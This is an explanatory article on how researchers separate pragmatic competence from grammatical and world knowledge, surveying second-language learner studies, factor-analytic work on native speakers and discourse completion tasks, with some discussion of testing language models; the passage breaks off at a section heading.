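# Measuring pragmatic competence separately from knowledge in language models

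## What is pragmatic competence, and what is it separated from?

Pragmatic competence is the ability to understand what speakers mean in context and to say what suits the situation. Researchers on second-language learning distinguish it from grammatical competence, which is command of a language's word forms, sentence structure and literal word meanings. A student who emails a professor "Give me another week for the essay" has made no grammatical mistake, but most professors would find the message rude. Another student who writes "Sorry for disturb you, Professor, but would it be possible I have one more week?" makes grammatical mistakes but gets the tone right. It is hard to tell whether language models can also have one ability without the other, because they write nearly faultless sentences and their training text is full of advice about manners.

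### From linguistic to communicative competence

The distinction grew out of a disagreement over the word "competence". In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky used "linguistic competence" to mean a speaker's knowledge of grammar, excluding the use of language. Dell Hymes, a linguistic anthropologist, replied that speakers also know when a sentence is appropriate, and he called the larger ability communicative competence. For Hymes it depended on tacit knowledge and "ability for use", and according to *Perspectives on language proficiency and aspects of competence* he included even composure and presence of mind in it. Celce-Murcia, Dörnyei and Thurrell (1995) point out in *Communicative Competence* that the social side of language ability was at first everything that Chomsky's notion had left out. Later models mostly divide this social side into parts.

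In 1980, Michael Canale and Merrill Swain turned Hymes's idea into a framework for teaching and testing, with three components. Grammatical competence covered vocabulary, word formation, sentence grammar and pronunciation. Strategic competence was the ability to repair a conversation that has broken down, for instance by paraphrasing a forgotten word. Sociolinguistic competence covered everything about fitting language to its social setting. None of the three is named for pragmatics, but Kasper and Rose, in *Pragmatics in language teaching*, place pragmatic ability within sociolinguistic competence, under what Canale and Swain called "rules of use". In 1983, Canale split off a fourth component, discourse competence, the ability to join sentences into a coherent text. Schachter doubted that anyone could separate it cleanly, since the unity of a text depends partly on who is addressing whom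 and why.

In *Communicative language ability*, Bachman (1990) proposed a model for language testing that divides language competence into organizational competence, which covers grammar and the building of texts, and pragmatic competence. Pragmatic competence consists of illocutionary and sociolinguistic competence. Illocutionary competence is knowing how utterances perform speech acts, which are things done by saying something. For example, "It's cold in here" can be a remark about the room, a warning not to bring the baby in, or a request to turn on the heater. Sociolinguistic competence is the sensitivity to context that guides the choice among possible wordings. Knowledge of the world is separate from language competence in this model, and strategic competence connects them in all language use.

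Some of the placements are debatable, and they affect what a test score means. Bachman's 1990 model puts vocabulary under grammar, but a later version written with Adrian Palmer moves it to the pragmatic side, as Celce-Murcia and colleagues note. Bachman also classes naturalness as sociolinguistic. His example is a speaker who explains his yelling with "Because I have much anger with him", which is odd English but isn't offensive. A tester who follows these categories could record a "pragmatic" weakness in someone whose only trouble is with idiom. If a test is meant to measure what speakers can do beyond decoding a sentence, literal word meaning belongs with grammar.

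### Wording and social judgment

In 1983 Geoffrey Leech and Jenny Thomas distinguished two sides of pragmatic competence. Pragmalinguistic competence is command of the wordings used to perform acts such as requesting, refusing or apologising. Sociopragmatic competence is judgment of what a social situation calls for, given who is speaking to whom and about what. Kasper and Rose illustrate the difference with two English apologies, a bare "Sorry" and the elaborate "could you possibly find it in your heart to forgive me?" Fluent speakers know both, but knowing which to use after stepping on a stranger's foot takes social judgment. *A feasibility study for the application of AI-generated conversations in pragmatic analysis* (Chen, Li and Ye, 2024) gives the example of a job applicant who uses pragmalinguistic competence to avoid slang and organise her answers, and sociopragmatic competence to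 recognise that an interview demands formality.

Thomas also introduced the term "pragmatic failure", which Shleykina (2021) restates as the inability to understand what someone means by what they say. Failures can be pragmalinguistic or sociopragmatic, and speakers commit them as well as listeners. Kasper and Rose report that an exclamatory question like "What is this beauty!" is a conventional compliment in Egyptian Arabic. It is not one in English, so a learner who uses it there has judged correctly that a compliment is due but has chosen the wrong words for it. This failure is pragmalinguistic. Sociopragmatic failure can occur even in a speaker's first language. Bachman describes a salesperson who picks numbers out of the telephone directory and begins, "Hi, Lyle, this is Herb from All-American Storm Windows." Herb's English is perfect, but he has misjudged how familiar he can be with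 a stranger.

A single utterance seldom shows whether pragmalinguistic or sociopragmatic competence has failed. The student who wrote "Give me another week" may not know any softer English wording, or may believe that students are entitled to instruct professors. Researchers therefore use different measures for each. According to Chen and colleagues, they usually assess pragmalinguistic competence by sorting the wordings into types and counting them, and sociopragmatic competence by asking people how polite, direct or appropriate an utterance is. Thomas thought pragmalinguistics was somewhat like grammar, whereas sociopragmatics concerns proper behaviour. A learner may understand perfectly well how the locals behave and decide not to do the same, which neither measure would detect.

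### Meaning more than one says

Much of what pragmatics tests examine is indirectness. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Can you open the window?", which is literally a question about ability but can also serve as a request. Bachman cites a catalogue of eighteen strategies for requesting in English, sixteen of which don't use the word "request"; one of them is to promise the hearer a comic book.

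An implicature is what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. In an example that Ma and colleagues take from earlier literature, Ann asks, "Do you sell paste?" and Bill replies, "I sell rubber cement." Ann will conclude that Bill doesn't sell paste, though he hasn't said so. In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by a cooperative principle, under which hearers assume that speakers are trying to help the conversation along and interpret them accordingly. He spelled out the principle in four maxims.

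- **Quality:** be truthful. "Thanks a lot", said to someone who has just refused to help, is so plainly insincere that the hearer takes it as sarcasm.
- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange needs. "Some of the students passed" suggests that not all of them did.
- **Relevance:** keep to the point. "The shop opens at eight", in answer to "Is there any coffee?", conveys that there is none in the house.
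- **Manner:** be clear. A reviewer who writes that a tenor "produced a series of notes", when "sang" was available, is not praising him.

Grice's maxims help explain how a hearer recovers a meaning, but they are less useful for explaining why a speaker would hint at a request or apologize for making it. For that, most researchers use Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory. Its central notion is "face", roughly a person's self-esteem, which requests and refusals can threaten. Three social variables govern how much care a speaker takes. Power is relative status. A student asks the dean for a meeting more cautiously than the dean asks the student. Distance is how familiar the two people are. A speaker can say "Shove up" to a brother on a bench but not to a stranger. Imposition is how much the speaker is asking. Borrowing a car takes more preamble than borrowing a pen. Kasper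 and Rose treat the three as universal influences whose weight differs between communities. In one series of studies they cite, status affected Japanese speakers' strategies more strongly than Americans'.

### Three things called knowledge

Measuring pragmatic competence separately from knowledge makes sense only if "knowledge" is used more narrowly than in Kasper's (1997) *Can Pragmatic Competence Be Taught?*, which calls competence itself "a type of knowledge". The word has at least three narrower senses in which a person could have knowledge and still misread a hint or send a rude email.

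Knowledge of grammar includes knowing what words literally mean. World knowledge consists of facts about things, people and customs outside the language itself. Knowledge of the social rule is harder to define, because following a rule and being able to state it are separate abilities. Someone may write tactful emails all her life without being able to say what makes them tactful. Someone else may be able to explain that one does not give orders to a professor, but still give one when in a hurry. The ability to state a rule of appropriate use, whether or not one follows it, is metapragmatic knowledge, which a question such as "Is it polite to…?" tests. Having a rule does not guarantee using it. Kasper and Rose note that learners who are highly sensitive to context in their own language may underrate social distance and power when they speak a second one.

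An exchange from Bachman shows how a test can mix these up. During a storm, a host says to a guest, "It's nearly midnight!" and the guest answers, "It's raining cats and dogs." The host is asking the guest to leave, and the guest is refusing. Suppose a test asks what the guest meant, and a test-taker answers that the guest was describing the weather. He may not know the idiom, in which case he lacks a piece of English vocabulary. He may know the idiom but not that people avoid travelling home in a downpour, which is a fact about the world. He may come from a place where hosts tell guests outright to leave, so he doesn't hear the remark about midnight as a request or the reply as a refusal. Or he may know all of this, and be able to explain it if asked, but not have put it together. He gets the same mark in all four cases, but only the last is specifically a failure to use what he knows.

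Some researchers would object that not knowing the social rule is already a sociopragmatic deficit. This is a fair objection, since judging what a situation calls for requires some grasp of the norms. But knowing the rule can still be separated from applying it unprompted. The gap between the two could be wide in a language model, because a model can reproduce the contents of an etiquette manual on request.

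Pragmatic competence is also hard to separate from world knowledge. To understand that a final exam "turned out to be his Waterloo", a listener must know that the name stands for a crushing defeat. Bachman includes this in sociolinguistic competence, even though he separates real-world knowledge from language competence in his model. Someone who missed the allusion might be poor at interpreting figurative speech or might not know that Napoleon was defeated at Waterloo.

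### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) separates formal from functional linguistic competence, which is the best-known distinction in work on language models that resembles the learner researchers' one. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, including the meanings of words and their combinations. It covers knowing that "bnick" could not be an English word, that the dogs in my bedroom "are" and not "is" asleep, and that "a beautiful five days" is acceptable although "a days" is not. Functional linguistic competence is the set of capacities, not specific to language, that people need to use language in the world. Brain imaging and studies of brain damage motivated the distinction by suggesting that the two rely on different machinery in the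 brain. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) mentions researchers who dispute this, and reports mixed evidence of such a division inside models.

Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models had largely mastered formal competence, at least in English, while their functional competence remained patchy. One small model, trained on about as many words as a child might hear, scored 86% on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, against 89% for people. Functional competence covers more than pragmatics, so the split between formal and functional competence differs from the split between grammar and pragmatics. Its four domains are formal reasoning, world knowledge, situation modelling (keeping track of who and what is where as a story unfolds) and social reasoning. Pragmatics falls within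 social reasoning, together with theory of mind, which is working out what other people believe and want. A model could therefore count as functionally weak either because it gets a syllogism wrong or because it is curt with a bereaved customer.

Mahowald and colleagues illustrate the gap between formal and functional competence with a logical error that involves nothing social. Models recognised the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but could fail to infer that if the syntax is better, so is the semantics. Bachman's model would not place this error under pragmatic competence, and it separates world knowledge from pragmatics, whereas the formal/functional scheme groups them together. This grouping makes gains in functional competence harder to interpret. Hanna and colleagues observed in 2025 that intensive later training had markedly improved models' reasoning, which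 raises functional competence but doesn't show whether models have become better at taking a hint. Pragmalinguistic competence also fits the scheme awkwardly. The convention that "could you" introduces a request seems formal because it is a regularity of English, but also functional because its purpose is to get something done with another person.

### How a model learns to answer

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of writing, mostly from the web, using the tokens before it. They adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its prediction errors. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. After "Could you tell me when the library closes?" it may produce a second question. Instruction tuning then trains the model to follow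 requests, typically using examples of instructions paired with good responses. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Mahowald and colleagues point out that grammatical skill appears in models with pretraining alone, whereas functional skills often depend a good deal on later training. Courtesy probably depends on later training too. If the people comparing answers prefer polite ones, the model will become polite, but it may be equally polite to a professor, a close friend and a stranger asking for money.

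## Do grammar and pragmatics come apart in people?

If grammatical and pragmatic competence are separate abilities, some people should be good at one and poor at the other. Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation. It is most convincing when some people are weak only in grammar and others only in pragmatics, because a weak score on one test may only mean that the test was harder. Researchers have looked for dissociations among language learners by comparing people who learned the language in different places, and among native speakers by giving the same people many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together.

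### Which mistakes learners notice

In the classic study of learners, *Do Language Learners Recognize Pragmatic Violations?*, Bardovi-Harlig and Dörnyei (1998) showed 20 short filmed scenes to 543 learners of English and 53 teachers in Hungary and the United States, and to another 112 people in Italy who spoke English as a foreign language. The learners in Hungary lived where English is not the everyday language, while those in the United States had various first languages and heard English all around them.

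The film followed two students through their school day, and viewers judged the last line of each scene. According to *Replication in L2 pragmatics* (Bardovi-Harlig, 2026), eight of these lines were grammatical but inappropriate, eight were appropriate but ungrammatical, and four were both grammatical and appropriate. For *Regulatory focus predicts individual differences in pragmatic versus grammatical awareness and sensitivity*, Zhang and Papi (2024) later recorded the same scripts as audio. In one, a teacher calls on Anna to present her talk, and she replies, "I can't do it today, but I will do it next week." Her reply is grammatical but inappropriate, because she doesn't apologise or ask whether next week would suit the teacher.

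The learners watched each scene twice, the first time without answering. On the second showing, an exclamation mark appeared before the line they had to judge. They ticked whether the line was good or bad, then rated how bad it was on a scale from "not bad at all" to "very bad". Their answer sheets gave only the line, so they had to watch the scene to find out who was talking to whom.

The learners in the United States noticed more of the inappropriate lines than the ungrammatical ones and rated them as worse. The learners in Hungary noticed more of the ungrammatical lines and rated those as worse, and their teachers agreed that the grammatical errors were more serious. With only one group, the ranking might have reflected which kind of error the researchers had made more obvious. Because both groups watched the same film, more obvious errors of one kind should have stood out to both.

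More advanced learners showed their group's tendency more strongly. Takamiya's *Pragmatic and Grammatical Awareness in Learners of Japanese* reports that advanced students in Hungary rated both kinds of error more severely than lower-level students did, and considered grammatical errors worse than pragmatic ones. Advanced students in the United States considered pragmatic errors worse, and they rated grammatical errors less severely than lower-level students did. Bardovi-Harlig and Dörnyei concluded that the deciding factor was where people were learning.

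### Does it depend on living in the country?

That conclusion has held up only in part. *Pragmatic and grammatical awareness* (Niezgoda and Röver, 2001) used the same film with 48 students in Hawaii and 124 in the Czech Republic, by Takamiya's count. The Hawaii group, who according to Bardovi-Harlig had come to learn English and enjoy the beaches, rated inappropriate lines as much more severe than ungrammatical ones, as the earlier American group had. The Czechs were aspiring English teachers from the top 5% of the country's learners. They noticed more errors of both kinds than the Hawaii group and rated both as more serious, even though they didn't live among English speakers. The effect of proficiency also differed from the earlier study. In both places, the weaker students noticed more pragmatic than grammatical errors, and the stronger students did the opposite.

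In these comparisons the groups differed in first language as well as in setting. Schauer (2006), in *Pragmatic awareness in ESL and EFL contexts*, removed that difference by comparing 16 German students at a British university with 17 in Germany, and also tested 20 native speakers of British English. The original pattern held, with students in Britain noticing more pragmatic than grammatical errors and students in Germany noticing the reverse. When Schauer retested the students in Britain nine months later, they noticed more errors of both kinds, nearly as many as the native speakers, but judged only the pragmatic errors to be significantly worse than before.

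Groups of 16 and 17 students are small, so chance could have had a large effect on the results, and students who choose to go abroad may already care more about conversation. These explanations fit the change within the same students less well, although those students had already seen the film when they were retested. Bardovi-Harlig adds that Schauer's answer sheet also included the preceding line, so students could have judged the exchange without paying attention to the film.

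Years spent in a country don't guarantee the effect. When economic migrants in Greece took a similar test in Greek, both the newer and the longer-settled residents noticed grammatical violations more often than pragmatic ones and rated the grammatical ones as more severe. This may be partly because they had few opportunities to socialize with native speakers. If so, the effect depends on contact with people who react when the tone is wrong, and living in the country is only a rough guide to how much of that contact someone gets.

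Learners can also score points on the film test by rejecting a line for the wrong reason. A student who objects to Anna's reply because he wrongly believes that "will" should be "would" still earns a point for noticing a pragmatic error. Niezgoda and Röver trained some of their participants to tell grammatical errors from pragmatic ones, and these participants successfully classified the lines on another viewing. In interviews, Schauer told her participants how they had marked each line and asked them why. Her totals fell when she left out the errors they had misidentified, but the difference between the students in Britain and those in Germany remained.

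Zhang and Papi had 121 Chinese speakers at an American university judge whether each line in a test was fine, inappropriate in the situation or grammatically incorrect. On average, the students correctly identified 4.96 of the eight pragmatic errors and 2.96 of the eight grammatical ones. The severity ratings were 2.08 for pragmatic errors and 0.68 for grammatical ones, an apparent threefold difference, but Zhang and Papi counted every missed error as zero. Averaged over only the errors the students identified, the ratings were roughly 3.4 and 1.8 out of 5.

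Different factors predicted the two scores. Students who had lived longer in the United States identified more pragmatic errors but not more grammatical ones. Students with a strong "prevention focus", a tendency to be cautious and avoid mistakes, identified more grammatical errors but not more pragmatic ones. Self-rated proficiency in English predicted neither score. This pattern would be expected if people acquire the two kinds of awareness in different ways, but the answer format could explain some of it. A student inclined to call any odd line "inappropriate" would score higher on the pragmatic errors and lower on the grammatical ones. Answers to the four lines without errors could have revealed that habit, but Zhang and Papi left them out of the scoring.

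### Telling one ability from two

Group comparisons suggest that experience can push grammar and pragmatics in different directions, but they don't show how closely the two go together from one person to the next. Correlation measures that. If the correlation between two tests were 1, anyone's score on the first would predict their score on the second exactly, and if it were 0, the first score would be no help.

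The correlation between a grammar test and a politeness test can depend on the format of the tests as well as the abilities they measure. A weak correlation might mean that grammar and politeness are separate abilities, but if the grammar test was on paper and the politeness test was a conversation, shy people may have scored badly on the second even if they knew how to be polite. A strong correlation is ambiguous too, because people who are good at multiple choice tend to do well on any two multiple-choice tests. To address this problem, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design in 1959, in which researchers measure several abilities ("traits"), each with several methods.

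Testing grammar and politeness each by questionnaire and by interview gives four scores. If the two abilities are distinct and the tests work, the two grammar scores should correlate well with each other, and so should the two politeness scores. Both correlations should be higher than the one between grammar and politeness on the questionnaire. If the two questionnaire scores correlate most strongly, the researchers have mainly measured skill at answering questionnaires.

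A larger battery produces too many correlations to compare by eye. Factor analysis can show whether a few underlying abilities, or factors, could account for them all. It treats each score as partly due to a factor and partly specific to the test. A test's "loading" is the strength of its link with the factor. Two tests with loadings *a* and *b* should correlate at *a* × *b* if they belong to the same factor, and at *a* × *b* × *r* if they belong to different factors, where *r* is the correlation between the factors.

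Wilson and Bishop (2019) planned their study of native speakers, *If you catch my drift*, using simulated data in which each test had a loading of 0.7 on its factor and the two factors correlated at 0.2. Two tests of the same ability should then correlate at 0.49, and tests of different abilities at about 0.10. If the factors correlated at 1, every pair of tests would correlate at 0.49 and there would be no reason to distinguish two abilities. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide beforehand which tests belong together and check how well the predicted correlations match the real ones. In an exploratory analysis, they derive the groupings from the data.

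Lyle Bachman and Adrian Palmer combined the multitrait-multimethod design with confirmatory factor analysis in 1982. They tested 116 adult learners of English on three supposed abilities, measuring each with an interview, a writing sample, a multiple-choice test and a self-rating. They found evidence of a general factor, meaning that people who did well on one measure tended to do well on all of them, and of two narrower factors. One combined grammar with what they called "pragmatic competence", by which they meant vocabulary and the organisation of a text. The other was "sociolinguistic competence", which covered register, naturalness and cultural references. The social side of language was therefore separable from the rest, though naturalness and cultural references also involve idiom and world knowledge.

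Kirby Grabowski's speaking tests assess grammatical and pragmatic knowledge within a single conversation. Test-takers act out a role-play, and raters mark the same performance for grammar and, on other scales, for how well it suits the social situation. This is closer to real life than a questionnaire, since speakers have to attend to grammar and social appropriateness at the same time. But because all the marks come from one performance, a rater impressed by someone's fluency may be generous on every scale. Weak grammar can also lower the pragmatic mark of a speaker with sound social judgment, because someone who can't form "I was wondering whether you could" has fewer ways of being tactful.

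### Hints and grammar in native speakers

Clinicians have long described autistic people who have trouble with conversation despite good grammar and vocabulary, but tests have mostly failed to confirm this split. Wilson and Bishop note that two reviews had concluded that conversational skills are closely related to grammar and vocabulary ("core language"). Wilson and Bishop suspected that the tests were at fault. The usual pragmatic tests rely heavily on vocabulary or the ability to express oneself, and many of them examine politeness and knowledge of social rules, whereas Wilson and Bishop wanted to measure how well people infer meaning from context.

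Wilson and Bishop therefore wrote a test of implicature in very simple English, using words that children know by the middle of primary school. People watch two cartoon characters exchange a line each. One character asks, "Could you hear what the police said?" The other replies, "There were lots of trains going past." The viewer then has five seconds to answer whether the second character heard the police. Some items have plain answers instead, such as "I saw them standing on the platform" when the question is whether someone saw the policemen. People got 95% of these right, so they could handle the wording and format. For other items the correct response is "don't know", which Wilson and Bishop included so that people who missed a hint would feel free to say so.

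They gave this test and six others to 120 adults online and analysed the results of 112 after removing people with extremely low scores. The table shows how each of the other tests correlated with the implicature score.

| Test | What people had to do | Correlation with implicature |
|---|---|---|
| Fillers | Judge from an "um" or an "uh-huh" who would speak next | 0.38 |
| Grammar | Decide whether spoken sentences were grammatical | 0.32 |
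| Mental states | Describe how animated triangles were trying to influence each other | 0.27 |
| Awkward dialogues | Notice a tactless remark and explain it | 0.26 |
| Story inferences | Answer questions about things a short story left unstated | 0.22 |
| Vocabulary | Choose synonyms | 0.20 |

Wilson and Bishop preregistered the prediction that grammar, vocabulary and story inferences would form one factor, and the other four tests a second, "social understanding". On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, this model reached 0.95, against 0.87 for a model with a single factor, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). The story inferences fitted poorly, though, because they were more closely related to the social tests than the model allowed. When Wilson and Bishop moved them to the social factor, the index rose to 1.00. In this revised model the two factors correlated at 0.55, which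 means that they share about 30% of their variance and represent related but distinct abilities.

The individual correlations do not fit the two-factor model neatly. Implicature correlated more strongly with grammar than with three of the four other tests in the social factor. The awkward dialogues and the triangles, which should both require insight into other minds, correlated at only 0.10. Grammar and vocabulary, the only two tests left in the core factor after the revision, had by far the highest correlation in the study, at 0.46. The evidence for two factors therefore comes more from the correlation between grammar and vocabulary than from correlations among the social tests. Wilson and Bishop also revised the model after seeing the data, so the revision needs confirming in a new sample.

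Their results for implicature alone are easier to interpret. Grammar and vocabulary together explained about 9% of the variation in implicature scores, and all six tests explained 22%. The implicature test was reliable, so random error can't explain most of the rest. Many people evidently understood every word of these exchanges and still missed some of the hints. Little is known about why other people do better. Wilson and Bishop suggest that some listeners are quicker to look for a hidden point when a reply seems irrelevant.

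The two abilities are more closely related in children than in adults. Wilson and Bishop (2021), in *A novel online assessment of pragmatic and core language skills*, gave a similar battery to 390 children aged 7 to 13. Two factors could again be measured separately, but they correlated at 0.79, which means they shared about 62% of their variance. One explanation is that each ability helps the other develop. Children can use context to guess what a new word means, and knowing more words gives them more to draw inferences from. As in the adults, the pragmatic tests correlated only weakly with one another, and Wilson and Bishop concluded that pragmatics might be better understood as "a family of skills" that need separate tests.

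### One pragmatic ability or several?

Floyd, Jouravlev and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility on a much larger scale in *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*. Their 776 participants each spent eight hours on tasks that required them to understand more than a sentence's literal meaning. The tasks fell into three groups.

- **Social conventions:** people who did well on one of these tasks tended to do well on the others. They included understanding indirect requests and irony.
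- **Intonation:** listeners had to get meaning from the melody of speech. In an example from MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters*, someone who says "I wanted blue and black socks" with the stress on "black" implies that the black ones were forgotten.
- **Causal reasoning:** these tasks required inferences from general knowledge of how the world works. Working out that a guest who mentions a downpour would rather not travel home seems to be an inference of this kind.

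*A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, an earlier version of the paper, reports an exploratory factor analysis of scores from 376 people, allowing for differences in IQ. The researchers then repeated the study with 400 others, and the three groups of tasks largely reappeared. The second study also ruled out the possibility that the intonation tasks had grouped together only because people heard them instead of reading them. The researchers named the groups afterwards, and the names are their interpretation, since factor analysis shows which scores go together but not why.

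With only seven tests, Wilson and Bishop could hardly have found three pragmatic factors. Their "social" factor mixed story inferences, which rely on general knowledge, with noticing tactlessness, and a larger battery might have separated the two. But Floyd, Jouravlev and colleagues describe divisions within pragmatics, not between pragmatics and grammar. They allowed for IQ, which is not the same as allowing for vocabulary or skill with complicated sentences, so their results can't replace Wilson and Bishop's comparison.

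A single pragmatics score is hard to defend because two people with the same total could have different weaknesses. One might miss sarcasm, while the other might fail to see why a late train explains an empty chair. The same applies to language models, and text-only models have the further complication that they receive no intonation.

The results suggest that pragmatics can be only partly separated from knowledge. Some of what people ordinarily count as pragmatics is inference from world knowledge, and a test can't remove the knowledge without removing the inference. It can only check that the test-taker has the relevant facts. But skill with social conventions varied separately from causal reasoning, so a poor score on indirect requests doesn't just reflect poor reasoning about how the world works.

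Knowledge of social rules is harder to control for. MIT News describes the first group of tasks as depending on "our knowledge of social conventions and rules", and a person could score low on them because they don't know a convention or because they don't apply it. None of these batteries tested knowledge of conventions and the ability to apply them separately in the same person.

### How far the split goes

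Grammar and pragmatics are partly independent in people, though how independent varies a good deal between studies. Part of this variation comes from who takes the tests. Beginners who don't understand the words of an exchange can't pick up what it implies, so their grammar and vocabulary limit their performance on everything else. Adult native speakers all know enough for an ordinary conversation, and their vocabularies differ in rarer words, which seldom matter for understanding a hint. The correlation between grammar and pragmatics should therefore fall as more of the people in a sample can follow what is said. The correlations of 0.79 for children and 0.55 for adults fit this account, although the two test batteries were not identical.

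Zhang and Papi note that, in most studies, better grammar helps language learners understand and produce appropriate language, but they also cite cases in which less proficient learners behaved more like native speakers than more proficient ones did. Studies of particular constructions have found that some learners master a form before they learn its social uses, while others can make requests or refusals before they have the grammar a native speaker would use.

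The choice of test matters at least as much. *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind*, a paper on autistic children, proposes that pragmatics has no fixed relation to grammar or to the understanding of other minds, because some pragmatic tasks draw mainly on language and others on understanding what a speaker intends. A study will therefore find that pragmatics depends on grammar if it uses the first kind of task, but not if it uses the second.

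Learners can also recognise a mistake and still make it. One learner of Japanese in Takamiya's study correctly identified 83% of the inappropriate lines on a judgment test. But when she had to write what she would say to stop a roommate from turning on the television, she began with a flat "No".

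## How does a discourse completion task work, and can a model take one?

A discourse completion task (DCT) describes a situation and asks participants what they would say in it. Takamiya used a form of DCT when asking learners of Japanese to write what they would say to a roommate. Since the 1980s, researchers have used DCTs to compare how people request, apologise and refuse in different languages, because hundreds of people can answer the same questions in a short time. A language model can also take a DCT, but its answers can't always be interpreted in the same way as a person's.

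### What an item contains

The DCT developed from a vocabulary exercise. In 1978 Levenston and Blum asked learners to fill a gap in a short text with one word. Four years later Shoshana Blum-Kulka made the gap a whole turn in a conversation, as Eva Ogiermann recounts in her chapter of *Methods in Pragmatics* (Jucker, Schneider and Bublitz, 2018). DCTs now typically have 8 to 12 items. In one of Ogiermann's examples, your flatmate is going to the grocer's and offers to get you something, and there is no toothpaste left. From this description, participants know that the two people are equals who know each other well, and they have something to ask for.

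Some items stop there. Others add a question such as "What do you say to her?", which makes it clear that participants should answer in speech and that the flatmate is a woman. A third kind supplies part of the dialogue. In an item from the largest DCT study, the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, a student called Miriam has forgotten to return a teacher's book. The teacher expresses hope that she has brought it, Miriam's line is blank, and the teacher then says, "OK, but please remember it next week." Because this closing line, or rejoinder, makes sense only if Miriam has apologised or admitted fault, the item can show how people apologise but not whether they would.

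Researchers have to decide how explicitly to ask for the speech act they want to study. If they ask "How do you apologise?", they get plenty of apologies, but participants no longer have to work out that an apology is due, which is part of sociopragmatic competence. If they only ask for a reaction, some people will describe what they would do, perform a different speech act or say nothing. Some studies let participants opt out and ask them why, and researchers can learn about local ideas of politeness from their reasons.

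Researchers study power, distance and imposition by varying them from one item to the next. Power usually has three levels (the other person is above, level with or below the speaker), and so does distance (friend, acquaintance or stranger). With two levels of imposition, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, which is more than the number of items in most DCTs. Many studies therefore keep one or more variables constant. Ogiermann gives a design with eight items, all between equals. Four involve friends and four involve strangers, and two of each are men. If imposition also stays the same, researchers can compare the average answer to friends with the average answer to strangers and attribute the difference to distance.

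The comparison is never perfectly controlled, because the items describe different situations. A request to a boss at work differs from a request to the same boss at a party, and knowing someone well is different from liking them. Researchers could keep the situation and change only the person, having the participant step on a stranger's foot in one item and a friend's foot in another. But participants who saw both would guess the purpose and might answer mechanically. Separate groups could each take one version, but Ogiermann points out that few situations suit every relationship, because people would ask some things only of someone close.

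Most participants are students, who seldom have authority over anyone, so few DCT situations give the speaker more power than the hearer. Chen and colleagues selected 74 published situations for their study of ChatGPT, and the speaker had more power in only 12 of them.

### Writing, speaking and choosing

In a written DCT, participants have time to think and revise, even if the instructions tell them to write the first thing that comes to mind. In an oral DCT they say their answer aloud, so the recording captures hesitation and tone, but nobody replies. A role play adds a partner who replies, so a refusal can develop over several turns. According to Ogiermann, studies comparing role plays with written DCTs mostly find similar expressions in both, although people say more in role plays and use a wider range of strategies. One study found written requests more direct than spoken ones, but another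 found written refusals more polite.

Turnbull (2001), in *An appraisal of pragmatic elicitation techniques for the social psychological study of talk*, found a more serious difference. He expected people to take more trouble over refusing someone of high status than someone of low status. They did so in role plays and in an experiment in which they didn't know that anyone was studying their talk, but not in written or oral DCTs, even though detecting the effect of status is one of a DCT's main purposes. Both kinds of DCT also produced refusals unlike natural ones. Role-play refusals were close to natural ones, though rather repetitive and long-winded. Turnbull studied only refusals, which people often negotiate over several turns, so the result may not apply to speech acts that take a single turn.

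In a multiple-choice DCT, participants choose from prewritten answers. In an example from O'Grady (2023), *An AI Generated Test of Pragmatic Competence and Connected Speech*, a student learns that a library book is late and he owes two pounds. One option is a brief apology, another promises that this "will never happen again", and a third asks how he can make it up to the librarian. All three are grammatical, so grammar alone won't identify the best one. Multiple-choice answers are quick to mark, but O'Grady notes that they test only passive knowledge, because someone may recognise a suitable apology without being able to produce one.

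The options also take work to write. In *A Cross-Cultural Exploration*, Jafari and Dowlatabadi (2025) built a test of requests and apologies in eight phases, with 21 native speakers of English and 126 Iranian and Iraqi learners. They collected examples, asked how likely each situation was, and had people judge its social features before piloting the items. They also describe an earlier procedure that kept a situation only if over 70% of judges agreed about its power, distance and imposition. Without such a check, an answer may look wrong only because the participant understood the relationship differently from the researcher.

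### How researchers code an answer

Researchers need to sort free answers into categories before comparing them. The most influential scheme is the one Blum-Kulka and Elite Olshtain published in 1984 for the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which compared requests and apologies in five languages, including three varieties of English.

The coder first finds the head act, the part of the answer that could serve as the request on its own. In "Sam, could you turn the music down? I've got an exam tomorrow", the head act is "could you turn the music down?" The name "Sam" only gets his attention, and the exam is the reason for the request. The coder then assigns the head act to one of three levels of directness, which the scheme divides into nine strategies.

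The wording of a direct request makes its purpose plain. It may be an imperative ("Turn the music down"), name the act ("I'm asking you to turn the music down"), or state an obligation or a wish ("You'll have to turn it down", "I want you to turn it down"). Hedged requests such as "I'd like to ask you to turn it down" also count as direct. A conventionally indirect request uses a form that speakers habitually treat as a request, usually a question about ability or willingness ("Could you turn it down?") or a suggestion ("How about turning it down?"). Non-conventionally indirect requests are hints. "The music is very loud" is a strong hint because it mentions the music, while "I've got an exam tomorrow" is a mild one if the speaker says nothing else.

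Two further categories cover ways speakers make a request easier to accept. Softeners are part of the head act. They can be grammatical, such as the past tense and the "if" clause in "I was wondering if you could", or words and phrases such as "please", "possibly" and "do you think". Supporting moves come before or after the head act. The speaker may give a reason, check that the hearer is free, offer something in return, or acknowledge an objection before the hearer raises it. The scheme also includes devices that make a request more forceful, such as swearing.

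For apologies, coders look for an explicit formula such as "I'm sorry", an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer to repair the damage and a promise that it won't happen again. One answer may contain several of these categories.

The three levels are still in use. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) used them as the basis for a set of 102 indirect requests in English and Korean, which they used to test models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Kim and colleagues also caution against reading directness as rudeness. In Korean and Japanese, deference depends heavily on rank and age, and a direct request in suitably honorific language may be polite.

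### Coding and scoring two answers

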